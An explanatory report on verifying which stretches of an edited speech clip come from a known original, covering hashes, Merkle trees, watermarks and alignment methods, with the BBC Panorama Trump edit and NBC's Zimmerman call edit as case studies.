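# Verifying which parts of an edited speech recording come from the original

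## What verifying part of a recording requires

Partial verification of speech recordings means showing which stretches of an edited recording come from a known original, and where in that original they were. Many listeners hear only a cut and compressed version of a recording, because news programmes quote speeches, people post clips of interviews, and platforms re-encode uploads. The original is the recording a verifier starts from, as a broadcaster published it or a microphone captured it. The clip under test is the edited or quoted recording that someone wants to check. An issuer is the person or organisation that vouches for the original by signing it or hiding a mark in it.

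A single verdict of "authentic" or "fake" poorly describes a partially edited recording. In *Partially Edited Audio*, a survey of how people make and detect such recordings, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same file contains both altered and unaltered speech. They give the example of changing "I won the election" to "I stole the election". Calling the whole clip fake rejects three words that the speaker did say, while calling it authentic accepts "stole" as the speaker's own word.

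Forensic software usually searches the clip itself for traces of tampering. Partial verification mostly compares the clip with a trusted source instead, as *A Cross-Verification Approach for Protecting World Leaders from Fake and Tampered Audio* (2020) proposed for politicians whose speeches several news agencies record at once. Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test* that when a search finds no traces, the editor may still have worked seamlessly, or the whole recording may be synthetic. A match with a trusted source is a positive reason to trust the clip, and better editing tools do not weaken it. This method requires someone to have a trusted source.

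Even a perfect match between a clip and the original recording does not establish that the original shows what happened in front of the microphone. Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, define an authentic copy as one that is true to the original, and they leave that question aside. Under their definition, a faithful clip of a staged interview is authentic.

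### Edits and harmless changes

Suppose a politician says in a long speech, "We will not raise taxes this year." An editor can alter the sentence in six basic ways.

| Edit | What the editor does | What listeners then hear |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Keeps one continuous stretch and drops what lay before and after it | We will not raise taxes |
| Deletion | Cuts a stretch out of the middle and closes the gap | We will raise taxes this year |
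| Insertion | Adds sound at a point where there was none | We will not raise taxes much this year |
| Replacement | Puts other sound in the place of a stretch | We will not cut taxes this year |
| Reordering | Moves a stretch to another place in the same recording | Will we not raise taxes this year |
| Joining two recordings | Continues with a stretch from a different speech | We will not raise taxes on the rich |

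All of these except the crop create at least one splice, a point where two stretches of audio meet that were not adjacent before. A crop can still mislead. One that starts just after "not" leaves "raise taxes this year", which sounds like a demand. Deletion is the easiest way to reverse a statement. *Point to the Hidden* (Moussa, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a paper on forensic splice detection, gives the example of cutting "not" from "I do not agree".

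The sound added in an insertion or replacement can be synthetic, or it can be copied from elsewhere in the same speech, with the same voice and room, or from another recording. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of copying because material from a second recording may carry traces of a different device, while material copied within one recording does not. The difference matters less to a verifier who holds the originals and can trace each piece to its source, whether the pieces come from one original or two.

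Benign transforms are changes made during ordinary distribution that leave the words and the voice as they were. They include compression, resampling (changing how many sound measurements per second the file stores) and changes in volume. Social media platforms convert nearly all uploads into their preferred formats. Moussa and colleagues note that saving a forgery as an MP3 can blur the traces of editing, so the same kind of conversion can also help a forger. Listeners can't hear why such a change was made, so compression alone is not evidence that a recording is either forged or genuine.

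Neural speech editors make it harder to define which parts of a recording are original. Such a program turns the recording into a sequence of codes, replaces the codes for one word, and decodes the sequence into sound again. As *PartialEdit* (2025) describes, the whole output goes through this process, including the words that nobody meant to change. Zhang and colleagues say that someone who needs the original signal should flag those words, but someone who cares only about altered content need not. A forger can also keep the other words out of this process by pasting only the new word into the original recording, which is how *PartialEdit* built its collection of test recordings.

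### Hashes, signatures and trees

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from data. SHA-256, one of the functions in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute, turns a message of practically any length into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given code, or two different messages that produce the same one. Changing even one bit of a message will almost certainly change its code. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold identical files by comparing the 256-bit codes, without sending each other the files.

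A hash does not show who computed it, so the issuer adds a digital signature. A signing algorithm combines the hash with a key that only the issuer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists the uses of signatures as detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party. The last use matters for speech because the person who doubts a clip is often neither its publisher nor its editor.

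Hashing the whole recording, signing the hash and publishing the signature works for people who receive the file untouched, but for almost no one else. Simmons and Winograd take the case of a viewer who downloads a 30-minute news programme and cuts a 20-second clip to share. The broadcaster's hash covers all 30 minutes, so it can't be reproduced from the clip. Re-encoding breaks the scheme even without a cut, because it changes the bytes that represent the speech. Both changes are innocent, and Simmons and Winograd worry that if a platform raised an alarm at each of them, its users would soon learn to ignore alarms.

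A Merkle tree removes the first of these obstacles. The issuer divides the recording into chunks, fixed-length stretches of perhaps one or two seconds, and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single code, the root, remains, and signs only the root. With four chunks, whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the tree takes three further steps:

*g* = H(*a*, *b*)  
*h* = H(*c*, *d*)  
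*k* = H(*g*, *h*)

Here H is the hash function and *k* is the root. Suppose someone quotes only the third chunk. The issuer supplies two codes with it, *d* and *g*. The verifier hashes the chunk to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, combines *g* with *h* to get *k*, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the chunk belonged to the signed recording. The verifier doesn't need the other three chunks. The pair (*d*, *g*) is called an inclusion proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines this as the shortest list of extra nodes needed to recompute the root. The order in which the codes combine also establishes that the chunk was third of four.

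These proofs stay small because each step up the tree halves the number of codes. A half-hour speech in two-second chunks has 900 leaves, and a proof for any one of them takes at most ten codes, or 320 bytes. Laurie and colleagues also give leaves and inner nodes different prefixes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a piece of content.

A verifier can use the tree to check a quotation if the quotation contains whole chunks whose bytes haven't changed. Compression changes the bytes of every chunk, so none of them match their leaves in the tree. For a recording to stay verifiable after re-encoding, the issuer has to rely on something other than exact bytes.

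### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from how audio sounds, and it should stay similar as long as the sound does. To make a simple one, the software could check whether the energy in each of a few dozen frequency bands has risen or fallen since a moment ago, and record a 1 or a 0 for each band. Turning the volume down scales every band equally, so the rises and falls stay the same and the code doesn't change. Compression changes a few bits, but if the words are different, about as many bits differ as would by chance. The verifier counts the differing bits and accepts the match if the count is low.

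This tolerance makes a match less certain. In *MerkleSpeech*, a design for signing speech chunk by chunk, Ono (2026) warns that fingerprints lack the collision resistance of cryptographic hashes, so two different stretches of speech can have the same fingerprint. How convincing a match is depends on how well the fingerprint distinguishes different speech.

Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark changes the audio by adding a signal that software can detect but listeners barely notice, if at all. The bits in this signal are called its payload. The US television standards body ATSC has published an audio watermark that is already in commercial use for interactive television, and Simmons and Winograd propose using it to trace news clips. It divides the sound into 1.5-second cells, each carrying a 50-bit packet with two numbers. The server code stays constant throughout a recording or channel and leads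 to the issuer's computer. The interval code rises by one with each cell. Any readable cell therefore identifies both the source and the cell's position in that recording or channel. In ATSC's tests, compression to 32 kilobits per second in stereo did not reduce the watermark's performance, and trained listeners could not reliably tell marked from unmarked sound.

Simmons and Winograd nevertheless do not trust the mark itself, because anyone who handles the recording can alter or remove it. They use it only as a pointer to a manifest, a signed record of what the recording is, who issued it and how to check it, and they trust the signature on that manifest. Falsified audio can still carry a valid pointer, since the two numbers in the cell do not depend on the words in the cell.

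### The verification map and five requirements

An edited clip calls for a verification map, a timeline that labels each stretch of the clip verified or unverified and ideally gives its source position, the time in the original from which the stretch came. Ono's system produces such a timeline and gives a reason for each failure, such as an unreadable watermark, a missing manifest, an invalid signature or a fingerprint that does not belong to the signed tree. Producing a map that stays reliable under the six edits and the benign transforms above requires five things.

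1. The method has to recognise a short stretch on its own, without the rest of the recording. A quotation may last three seconds and an edit a fraction of one. Ono's chunks last two seconds, so a half-second insertion in the middle of a chunk spoils the whole chunk, and the map cannot locate the damage any more finely. Overlapping chunks would sharpen the boundaries at the price of more marks and more computation. An ATSC detector needs at least 1.5 seconds of sound, and 2.25 on average, before it has its first packet.

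2. It has to identify the original. A bare signal that "this is genuine speech from a known issuer" would stay on across a join between two speeches, and the sentence about taxes on the rich would pass.

3. It has to give the source position. Chunk numbers do this coarsely. The ATSC timeline, once a detector has locked on to it, is accurate to about two milliseconds, although the boundaries of an edit are uncertain by about a second.

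4. It has to tie the mark to the words actually spoken. Otherwise a forger can change a word underneath a valid mark, or move a valid mark on to other speech.

5. It has to survive benign transforms, since almost no clip reaches a listener without them.

Watermarks with a payload are good at establishing identity and position and at surviving processing, but they are only weakly bound to the words spoken. A Merkle tree over the recording's exact bytes binds the content as tightly as cryptography allows, but verification fails once a platform re-encodes the audio.

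### Why binding and survival pull apart

MerkleSpeech uses a watermark and a tree together, and Ono's measurements show the conflict. Ono applied each transform to 90 watermarked chunks, then ran a lenient and a strict check. The lenient check requires a readable watermark that leads to a validly signed manifest. The strict check also recomputes the chunk's fingerprint and looks for it in the signed tree. Every chunk passed the lenient check after resampling, 86% passed after a filter that keeps roughly the telephone band, and 61% passed with noise 20 decibels below the speech. No chunk passed the strict check in any of these three cases. Chunks passed it only after mild clipping, which hardly changed the signal.

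The zero occurs because Ono's tree contains a cryptographic hash of each fingerprint. Fingerprints were invented to tolerate small differences, which a verifier measures by comparing two fingerprints and counting the bits that differ. But if one bit of a fingerprint flips, its hash becomes a different number, so a near miss looks the same as a complete mismatch.

Ono regards this as intended behaviour and concludes that a chunk that passes the lenient check but fails the strict one carries the issuer's mark and has changed since it was marked. That is correct, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes from forgery. The chunk may only have been resampled, or someone may have replaced a quarter of a second of speech while enough of the watermark survived around the new word. Watermarks include error correction so that the payload survives noise and compression, and this correction works just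 as well when the damage is a forged word.

A fingerprint that tolerates harmless changes would help. Ono suggests using a neural network that has learned general features of speech, but concedes that this would weaken the guarantee. A replaced "not" may fill only an eighth of a two-second chunk, while compression slightly alters the whole chunk. If the code summarises the chunk as a whole, compression can therefore change it more than the replaced word does, and no threshold will then separate the two. This problem may be avoidable, since a code that followed the words closely and ignored everything else would tolerate compression and still detect the replacement. But a design doesn't have this property automatically, and good results against noise are not evidence that it does.

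### The deletion problem

Labeling each moment of a clip as verified or unverified cannot reveal a deletion, even if every label is correct. A moment is verified if its sound comes from the original. If an editor deletes "not" from "We will not raise taxes this year", all the remaining sound still comes from the original, so the whole clip is correctly labeled verified, just as an honest crop would be. The labels cover only the sound that remains, so none of them can mark the missing word.

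Source positions reveal the cut. Suppose the sentence began exactly ten minutes into the speech and each word took half a second.

| Time in clip | Words | Label | Source position | Source position minus clip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.0 s | We will | Verified | 10:00.0–10:01.0 | 10:00.0 |
| 1.0–3.0 s | raise taxes this year | Verified | 10:01.5–10:03.5 | 10:00.5 |

The difference in the last column stays constant through an uncut stretch because the clip and the original advance together. Here it jumps by half a second, the length of the missing word, and the map shows which half-second of the original to listen to. After an insertion, the difference drops by the length of the added sound. Reordering makes the source position run backwards somewhere, and a join between two recordings switches the source from one to the other. A deletion shifts everything after it relative to the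 original, but a replacement of equal length leaves the difference the same on both sides, so it can be detected only within the replaced stretch. This is why Lei and colleagues found short replacements much harder to catch than deletions or insertions.

A window of sound that straddles a cut matches nothing in the original, so a checker may mark it unverified. This is a useful but unreliable hint, because a cut that falls exactly between two chunks leaves no such window. A small cut can also fail to show up in the chunk numbers. If an editor removes 0.3 seconds from the middle of chunk 43, the map may read 42, unverified, 44, with no number skipped. The loss shows only in the timing, because chunk 44 begins 3.7 seconds after the start of chunk 42 instead of 4.0 seconds, as in the original. Source positions therefore have to be finer than the shortest cut that matters, which may be a single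 short word such as "not".

A jump shows that something is missing, but not whether it matters. Removing a cough can produce the same half-second jump as removing a word like "not". A jump of many minutes, like the one in the BBC's *Panorama* programme that joined two passages of a speech by Donald Trump, may be a fair summary or a distortion. Someone has to listen to the missing part of the original to judge whether the cut changed the meaning.

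### Unverified does not mean fake

A stretch of audio can go unverified without being forged. It may be a reporter's voice-over, which doesn't come from any original speech. A second camera may have recorded the same words for an organisation that doesn't sign its recordings. Noise and echo can also make genuine audio fail. In Ono's tests every chunk was genuine, but none passed even the lenient check when noise was only 10 decibels below the speech, or when the audio had the echo of a moderately reverberant room.

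The wording of the label should reflect this. For clips without a counterpart in the archive, Lei and colleagues suggest "No match found with NBC", which gives only the result of searching a named collection. Calling a clip "fake" would require facts that the waveform doesn't contain, since Zhang and colleagues make that label depend on whether the editor disclosed the change, whether the speaker consented and what the listener was entitled to assume.

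## The BBC's edit of a Trump speech

A clip can mislead even when every second of it comes from the original. On 28 October 2024, eight days before the US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast the hour-long documentary *Trump: A Second Chance?* Almost 34 minutes in, it showed 12 seconds of Donald Trump's speech near the White House on 6 January 2021, shortly before some of his supporters stormed the Capitol. Viewers heard Trump say "We're going to walk down to the Capitol and I'll be there with you". He then seemed to continue immediately with "And we fight. We fight like hell", and to warn that otherwise "you're not going to have a country anymore".

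Trump spoke all of these words, but not in this sequence. The outside company that made the film joined three quotes from two sections of the speech, as Melley (2025) reported in *BBC apologizes to Trump over misleading edit*. Trump's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), which opened his lawsuit against the BBC, places these sections at 14:52 and 69:30 in a speech that lasted 70 minutes and 53 seconds. After the words about walking to the Capitol, Trump said that the crowd would cheer on "our brave senators". At 15:48, in a sentence the documentary left out, he said that they would soon march there "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard".

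In *Splicing and dicing the BBC's reputation*, Carne (2025) points out that the editors also made the smaller change of reversing the order of two of the three quotes. In the speech, Trump said "I'll be there with you" first and named the Capitol about 25 words later.

### Discovery, apology and lawsuit

The edit became a public scandal only a year after the broadcast. Michael Prescott, an external adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee until June 2025, had called it "distortion" in a memo. Someone leaked the memo, and the *Daily Telegraph* began publishing articles based on it on 3 November 2025, according to *The plan to bring down a giant* in the US journalism review CJR. Prescott later told British MPs that the BBC's management "did not accept there was a problem" with the programme, BreakingNews.ie reported. Yet anyone could have found the joins by comparing the clip with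 the full speech, which had been public since 2021.

The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. Four days later the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, apologised to Trump in a letter, and the BBC published a retraction. The BBC accepted that the edit had "unintentionally created the impression that we were showing a single continuous section", and that viewers had therefore wrongly understood Trump to be calling directly for violence. It denied that this was defamation.

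Trump sued the BBC in a federal court in Florida on 15 December 2025, seeking $5 billion for defamation and another $5 billion under a Florida law against unfair trade practices. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz threw out the trade practices claim and let the defamation claim go forward, without ruling on its merits (ABC News, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). The trial date is 3 May 2027 (Sanders, *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*, 2026). Before then Trump has to answer questions from the BBC's lawyers under oath. He cancelled an appointment to do so in October, and in early December Kuntz insisted that he testify by 22 January if the case is to continue (Reed, *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*, 2026).

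### What the two sides dispute

The parties agree on almost everything that software could check. The BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) describes the three quotes, says the two sections were about 54 minutes apart, and notes that Trump does not deny speaking the words. The BBC admits joining the quotes. The parties disagree about why the editors did it and whether it harmed Trump.

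Trump alleges that the BBC deliberately fabricated a call for violence to influence the election. In his complaint, he treats the omission of his sentence about peaceful protest as part of the same deception, because he said it less than a minute after the start of the section from which the editors took their first two quotes.

The BBC says the editors were condensing a long speech. Shah said they wanted to convey its message so that viewers could better understand how Trump's supporters had received it and what was happening on the ground. The BBC's lawyers add that more than 100 people charged over the attack told courts they had taken Trump's remarks as a call to action. The lawyers also argue that the clip was a small part of an hour-long film that gave Trump's supporters plenty of airtime.

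Intention matters because a public official who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Kuntz rejected the comparison with ordinary condensing. He wrote that the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different", and that the time between the two statements made it plausible that the BBC knew or should have known this. At this stage he had to decide only whether Trump's allegation was plausible, so a jury could still accept the BBC's explanation. But under his reasoning, source positions help find the missing words and can also be evidence of what an editor knew, if the gap between them is long.

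### Why a detector of synthetic speech would find nothing

In March 2026 Trump told reporters that the BBC had used artificial intelligence to put words in his mouth. Sanders calls this false, and Trump's own lawsuit instead accuses the BBC of rearranging words he did say.

Software that detects the traces a speech generator leaves in sound could have tested the claim Trump made to reporters. Trump spoke every word in the clip, so a perfect detector would report natural speech. That result would clear the BBC of generating a fake voice, but it would not show whether the clip had been edited. A viewer who saw the label "authentic" could easily think it ruled out editing.

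Software that searches for splices might do better, since the clip contains two, but without the full speech it could not measure how much an editor had removed. A digital signature on the finished documentary would not have exposed the problem either, because it would have proved only that the BBC published the film, which nobody disputes.

### The verification map

A perfect system that compared the clip with the full speech would produce the verification map below. The positions are approximate because the times come from Trump's complaint, which gives a start time for each section but not for each phrase.

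| Words in the clip | Label | Source position | Jump from the end of the previous quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| We're going to walk down to the Capitol | Verified | In the section that starts at 14:52 | None |
| and I'll be there with you | Verified | Earlier in the same section | Back about 30 words |
| And we fight, followed by the warning about losing the country | Verified | Just after 69:30 | Forward about 54 minutes |

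The edit shows up only in the last two columns. If the system divided the speech into numbered two-second chunks, as MerkleSpeech does, the chunk numbers would jump from about 450 to about 2,090 at the edit.

A player could use these positions to let a listener hear the part of the speech the editors skipped. The call to protest peacefully comes near the start of that part, so the listener would reach it in about a minute. Without such a player, the listener would have to know which sentence to look for in a part that takes up more than three quarters of the speech.

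The part of the speech after the last quote is also worth checking, because Trump again said there that the crowd was going to the Capitol, this time to give "weak" Republicans the "pride and boldness" to take back the country. Some listeners might count that in the BBC's favour, because it puts the march and the fighting talk close together in the original too. Others might say that it describes political pressure, not violence. Carne quotes the passage and still calls the edit "blatantly misleading".

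Without the source positions, the map could do more harm than no map. The BBC itself said the fault was that viewers thought they were hearing one continuous section. An unbroken bar marked "verified" under the clip would have strengthened that impression, and it would have looked like the result of a technical check. A viewer who suspected a cut might have dropped the suspicion.

A score based on the share of verified sound could even be higher for the misleading version. If the editors had put a reporter's voice between the two sections, saying "Almost an hour later, he told them", viewers would have known about the gap. But the reporter's sentence doesn't come from Trump's speech, so the map would show it as unverified, and this more honest clip would score lower than the one the BBC broadcast, which would score 100%.

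### NBC's edit of the Zimmerman call

A much shorter cut can change the meaning just as badly. In February 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer in Florida, called the police about Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old whom he shot dead minutes later. The following month NBC's *Today* programme played part of the call, edited so that Zimmerman said, "This guy looks like he's up to no good. He looks black."

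In the full recording, after "no good", Zimmerman said that Martin might be on drugs and was walking about in the rain. The dispatcher then asked whether he was black, white or Hispanic, and Zimmerman answered, "He looks black." NBC had removed the rest of Zimmerman's description and the dispatcher's question, which made his answer sound like his own reason for suspecting Martin. NBC apologised for the edit.

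This edit only deleted material, and the recording was audio only. A voice check would have correctly identified Zimmerman as the speaker of both sentences. A verification map would mark both sentences as verified and show a forward jump of several seconds between them.

The two cases show why it isn't enough to warn listeners only about long gaps. A one-minute threshold would catch the BBC's 54-minute jump but miss NBC's. A threshold of a few seconds would catch both, along with many harmless cuts. One of the BBC's own edits was probably harmless. Moving "I'll be there with you" after the mention of the Capitol makes the source position run backwards, which looks alarming on a map, but in both versions Trump promised to walk there with the crowd.

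Zimmerman sued NBC, and a Florida judge dismissed the case in 2014. In the BBC's defence, its lawyers now cite that decision, *Zimmerman v. Allen*, for the rule that anyone who sues a news organisation in Florida must prove actual harm. The judge thought Zimmerman could not do this because so many other outlets had also given him bad publicity. A court can therefore reject a claim over an edit without finding that the edit was fair.

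### Genuine parts and a fair quotation

A verification map can establish only origin, order and gaps. At a hearing in July 2026, Trump's lawyer Alejandro Brito argued that nothing else was relevant. KTVU's *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (2026) quotes him as saying the case was about "what he said relative to what was broadcast that he said". If Brito were right, the table above could hold most of the relevant evidence.

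The BBC's lawyer Sasha Dudding replied that the BBC should be able to investigate what Trump had meant by the speech. In a ruling on which evidence the BBC could gather, Magistrate Judge Enjoliqué Lett allowed questions about how people had understood the speech, but refused to reopen the whole history of the riot. The ruling also shows why comparing recordings can't settle whether the clip misled anyone, even with perfect source positions. A person still has to compare what viewers took from the 12 seconds with what they would have taken from the speech. The surrounding film also affects what viewers understood, because *Panorama* followed the clip with footage of the attack on the Capitol, which a map of the speech doesn't cover.

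Most cuts don't raise this question. Every day, broadcasters remove pauses, false starts and repetitions, and cut long interviews to a few sentences to fit a bulletin. Kuntz himself wrote that "editing is often required". Software that treated every jump as a sign of deception would flag nearly every edited interview. A neutral note such as "54 minutes omitted here", with a link to the missing part, would suit both a routine cut and a misleading one.

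Editors can give the same information with a sentence of narration or a visible break between two excerpts. This would probably have removed much of the problem, since the BBC's retraction faulted the clip for appearing continuous, not for using excerpts. It might not have satisfied Trump, who also objects that the edit left out his call for peaceful protest.

That objection would apply even to a clip with no splice. If the editors had quoted only the sentence in which Trump announced the walk to the Capitol, and then shown the riot, they would still have left out "peacefully and patriotically". The map would show one verified stretch with no jump, because the missing words would come after the quotation instead of inside it. A system could offer the minute before and after every excerpt, which would be just enough to reach the sentence at 15:48. But a speaker may qualify a statement half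 an hour later, and every short quotation leaves out almost all of the original. Someone who knows the whole speech has to decide which of the missing words a fair quotation needed.

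## Checking a clip against a trusted recording

Software can compare a clip with a trusted recording even if nobody signed or watermarked that recording. It finds the original in an archive, aligns the clip with it, and labels each moment of the clip as matching or not. Shan and Tsai's *A Cross-Verification Approach for Protecting World Leaders from Fake and Tampered Audio* introduced this procedure, called cross-verification, in 2020. The alignment shows where the matching parts of the clip occur in the original, which reveals deletions, and the labels reveal sound that isn't in the original.

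### Aligning with skips

Compression changes a recording's bytes, so the software compares descriptions of the sound rather than the bytes themselves. It divides both recordings into overlapping 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart, and computes 39 numbers for each frame. Thirteen of these are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe how a frame's energy is spread across low and high frequencies, on a scale modelled on human hearing. The other 26 describe how fast the coefficients are changing and whether that change is speeding up. The numbers differ between speech sounds, but compression usually shifts them only slightly.

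The software then calculates a distance *C*[*i*, *j*] between every frame *i* of the clip and every frame *j* of the original. For a ten-second clip and a three-minute original, this makes a grid of about 18 million distances. An alignment is a path through the grid. An unedited clip produces a straight diagonal path, which moves forward one frame in both recordings at each step.

To follow edits, Shan and Tsai adapted an algorithm that biologists use to compare proteins. Their path can match a frame of the clip with a frame of the original, at a cost equal to the distance between them. It can also skip a frame of the original for a fixed penalty *γ*, which lets it follow a deletion, or skip a frame of the clip for a penalty *α*, which lets it follow an insertion. The software computes the cost *D* of the cheapest path to each cell of the grid:

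*D*[*i*, *j*] = min( *C*[*i*, *j*] + *D*[*i*−1, *j*−1],  *γ* + *D*[*i*, *j*−1],  *α* + *D*[*i*−1, *j*] )

*D* equals *C* in the first row, so a path can begin anywhere in the original without a penalty. The only possible step in the first column is a skip in the clip. The best path ends at the cell with the lowest value in the last row, and the software traces it back from there.

Suppose the original is "We will not raise taxes", the clip is "We will raise taxes", and each word is a single frame. The distance between two identical words is 1, because compression has altered them a little, and the distance between two different words is 10. With *γ* = 1 and *α* = 2, *D* has the following values, with the best path in bold.

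| Clip word | We | will | not | raise | taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | **1** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| will | 3 | **2** | **3** | 4 | 5 |
| raise | 5 | 4 | 5 | **4** | 5 |
| taxes | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | **5** |

The path adds 2 for matching "We" and "will", 1 for skipping "not", and 2 for matching the last two words, for a total of 5. A straight path from the same starting point would total 22, because it would match "raise" with "not" and "taxes" with "raise".

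Dynamic time warping, the standard method for aligning recordings that run at different speeds, must pair every frame with something. It can pair one frame with several in the other recording, which suits a drawn-out vowel, but it can't skip any. In the example, it must pair "not" with "will" or "raise", which adds 10 and brings the total to 14. That path still has the lowest total because the example is so small. A real two-second deletion contains 200 frames, and pairing all of them with unrelated sound can add more to the total than misaligning the words on one side of the cut. The path with the lowest total then misses the deletion. Insertions cause the same problem in the other direction.

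If the penalty *α* is lower than the usual distance between matching frames, the best path skips the whole clip. If it is higher than the distance between mismatched frames, the path can't follow an insertion. Shan and Tsai therefore set *α* separately for each clip, at twice the median distance between the clip's frames and their closest matches. They set the penalty *γ* to 1 and found that values from 0.1 to 5 worked about equally well. Setting *γ* to zero would allow jumps of any length without penalty.

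### Results on Trump's speeches

Shan and Tsai tested the method on 50 recordings of Donald Trump from 2017 and 2018, each between one and three minutes long. They cut ten 10-second clips from each recording and made four versions of every clip. One was unedited, and the other three had an insertion, a deletion or a replacement, with the added sound taken from a different recording. They also compressed the clips to half the original's bitrate.

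With two-second edits, the path put 0.29% of the genuine frames more than 50 milliseconds from their true position, compared with 2.90% for the best of three versions of dynamic time warping. Compressing the clips further, to 96 kilobits per second, made almost no difference.

A small neural network then labels the frames. For each step of the path, its input is the kind of step and the distance between the two frames, with the steps before and after as context. Shan and Tsai measured the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of altered frames the software misses equals the share of genuine frames it flags.

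| Length of the edit | EER for frames |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.20% |
| 2 s | 0.43% |
| 1 s | 0.53% |
| 0.5 s | 1.28% |
| 0.2 s | 5.54% |
| 0.1 s | 15.14% |

They trained the network only on two-second edits, so it might do better on short ones if its training included them.

### Whether "not" is too short

A single edit of less than a second can greatly distort a recording's meaning, although Shan and Tsai doubted this. Adding or removing the word "not" can reverse a statement, and the word lasts about a quarter of a second when spoken quickly, which is near the 0.2-second row of the table. The difference between "can" and "can't" can be even shorter.

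With an EER of 5.54%, most flags on a clip with a short edit would be false alarms, because the edit fills so little of the clip. A ten-second clip has about 1,000 frames, and a 0.2-second replacement takes up 20 of them. At the threshold that gives this EER, the software would flag about 19 of the 20 altered frames and about 54 genuine ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. With a two-second replacement, it would flag 199 altered frames and only three genuine ones. An unbroken run of 19 flags might still stand out if the false alarms were scattered, but the false alarms could also cluster where the speaker mumbles or the audience claps.

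These labels matter when someone inserts "not" or replaces it with another word. A deleted "not" shows up only in the alignment, where the results for short edits are better. Missing a 250-millisecond deletion would put every later frame out of place by that amount and add heavily to the alignment error rate, yet that rate stayed below 1% at all six edit lengths. Only a quarter of the clips contained a deletion, so the rate for those clips alone could be up to about four times the average. Even so, the method seems much more likely to catch a missing "not" than one replaced with "now".

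### The Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test

In a paper first published by the IEEE in 2023, Lei and colleagues replaced the neural network with a statistical test so that a platform could justify its verdicts to the public. The test compares two hypotheses, that the clip is unedited and that it was edited, and aligns the clip separately under each.

If nobody edited the clip, the path must be a straight diagonal, and the software only has to find where it starts. In an edited clip, the path can switch between a matching state, where it can only move diagonally, and a tampered state, where it can only skip frames. The software penalizes each switch so that the path doesn't keep alternating.

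Where the two paths agree, the software assumes that the clip is genuine and calculates the mean and standard deviation *σ* of the difference between the clip and the original for each of the 39 features. This adjusts the test to the clip's compression. The software also estimates a larger standard deviation *τ* for unrelated speech. Lei and colleagues obtain *τ*² by adding the feature's variance in the clip to its variance in the original, because the variance of the difference between two unrelated sounds is the sum of their variances.

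The software then looks at the frames where the paths disagree and adds up one term for each frame and feature:

score = Σ [ ln(*τ*²/*σ*²) − *z*² + *w*² ]

Here *z* is the difference between the clip and the original along the straight path, after subtracting the mean and dividing by *σ*, and *w* is the corresponding difference along the edited path, divided by *τ*. A positive score suggests that the clip is unedited, and a negative score suggests that it is edited.

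Suppose the mean is 0, *σ* is 1 and *τ* is 5, so the logarithm is about 3.2. In a genuine stretch, the straight path might give a difference of 1, and the edited path, which pairs unrelated sounds, a difference of 5. Then *z*² and *w*² are both 1, and the term is about +3.2. After a deletion, the straight path pairs unrelated sounds and gives a difference of 5, so *z*² is 25. The edited path pairs matching sounds and gives a difference of 1, so *w*² is 0.04. The term is then about −22.

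Lei and colleagues concede that the formula treats neighbouring frames as independent, which they are not. It also differs from an ordinary likelihood ratio, which applies both hypotheses to the same observations, because each path pairs the clip with different frames of the original. The result is therefore better treated as a useful score than as a true probability ratio.

The test clips were harder than Shan and Tsai's in one respect, because the added sound came from elsewhere in the same recording. It had the same speaker, room and compression as the words around it, so it could be detected only by its content. The 100 original recordings came from 20 people reading scripts aloud. The table shows the EER for whole clips, in per cent.

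| Length of the edit | Insertion, all bitrates | Deletion, all bitrates | Replacement, 256 kbps | Replacement, 128 kbps | Replacement, 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 s | 0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 s | 0.2 | 0 | 33 | 34 | 38 |

The last row fits what Shan and Tsai's results suggested about "not". The test caught every quarter-second deletion without a false alarm, but a replacement of the same length provides only about 25 frames of evidence, and the 33% error rate isn't far from the 50% expected from guessing. Lei and colleagues note that some of these random edits may have replaced silence with silence, which wouldn't need to be detected. Replacing a spoken word may therefore be easier to detect than the 33% error rate suggests, but the test hasn't shown this.

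The method's main drawback for partial verification is that it scores the whole clip. A news report with two genuine excerpts and a reporter's voice between them would count as tampered. The path for an edited clip contains source positions that could go into a verification map, but Lei and colleagues evaluated only the verdict. An archive could still run the method with little computation per clip, because most of the roughly six seconds it took went into computing the original's features, which the archive could do once in advance.

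### Finding the original

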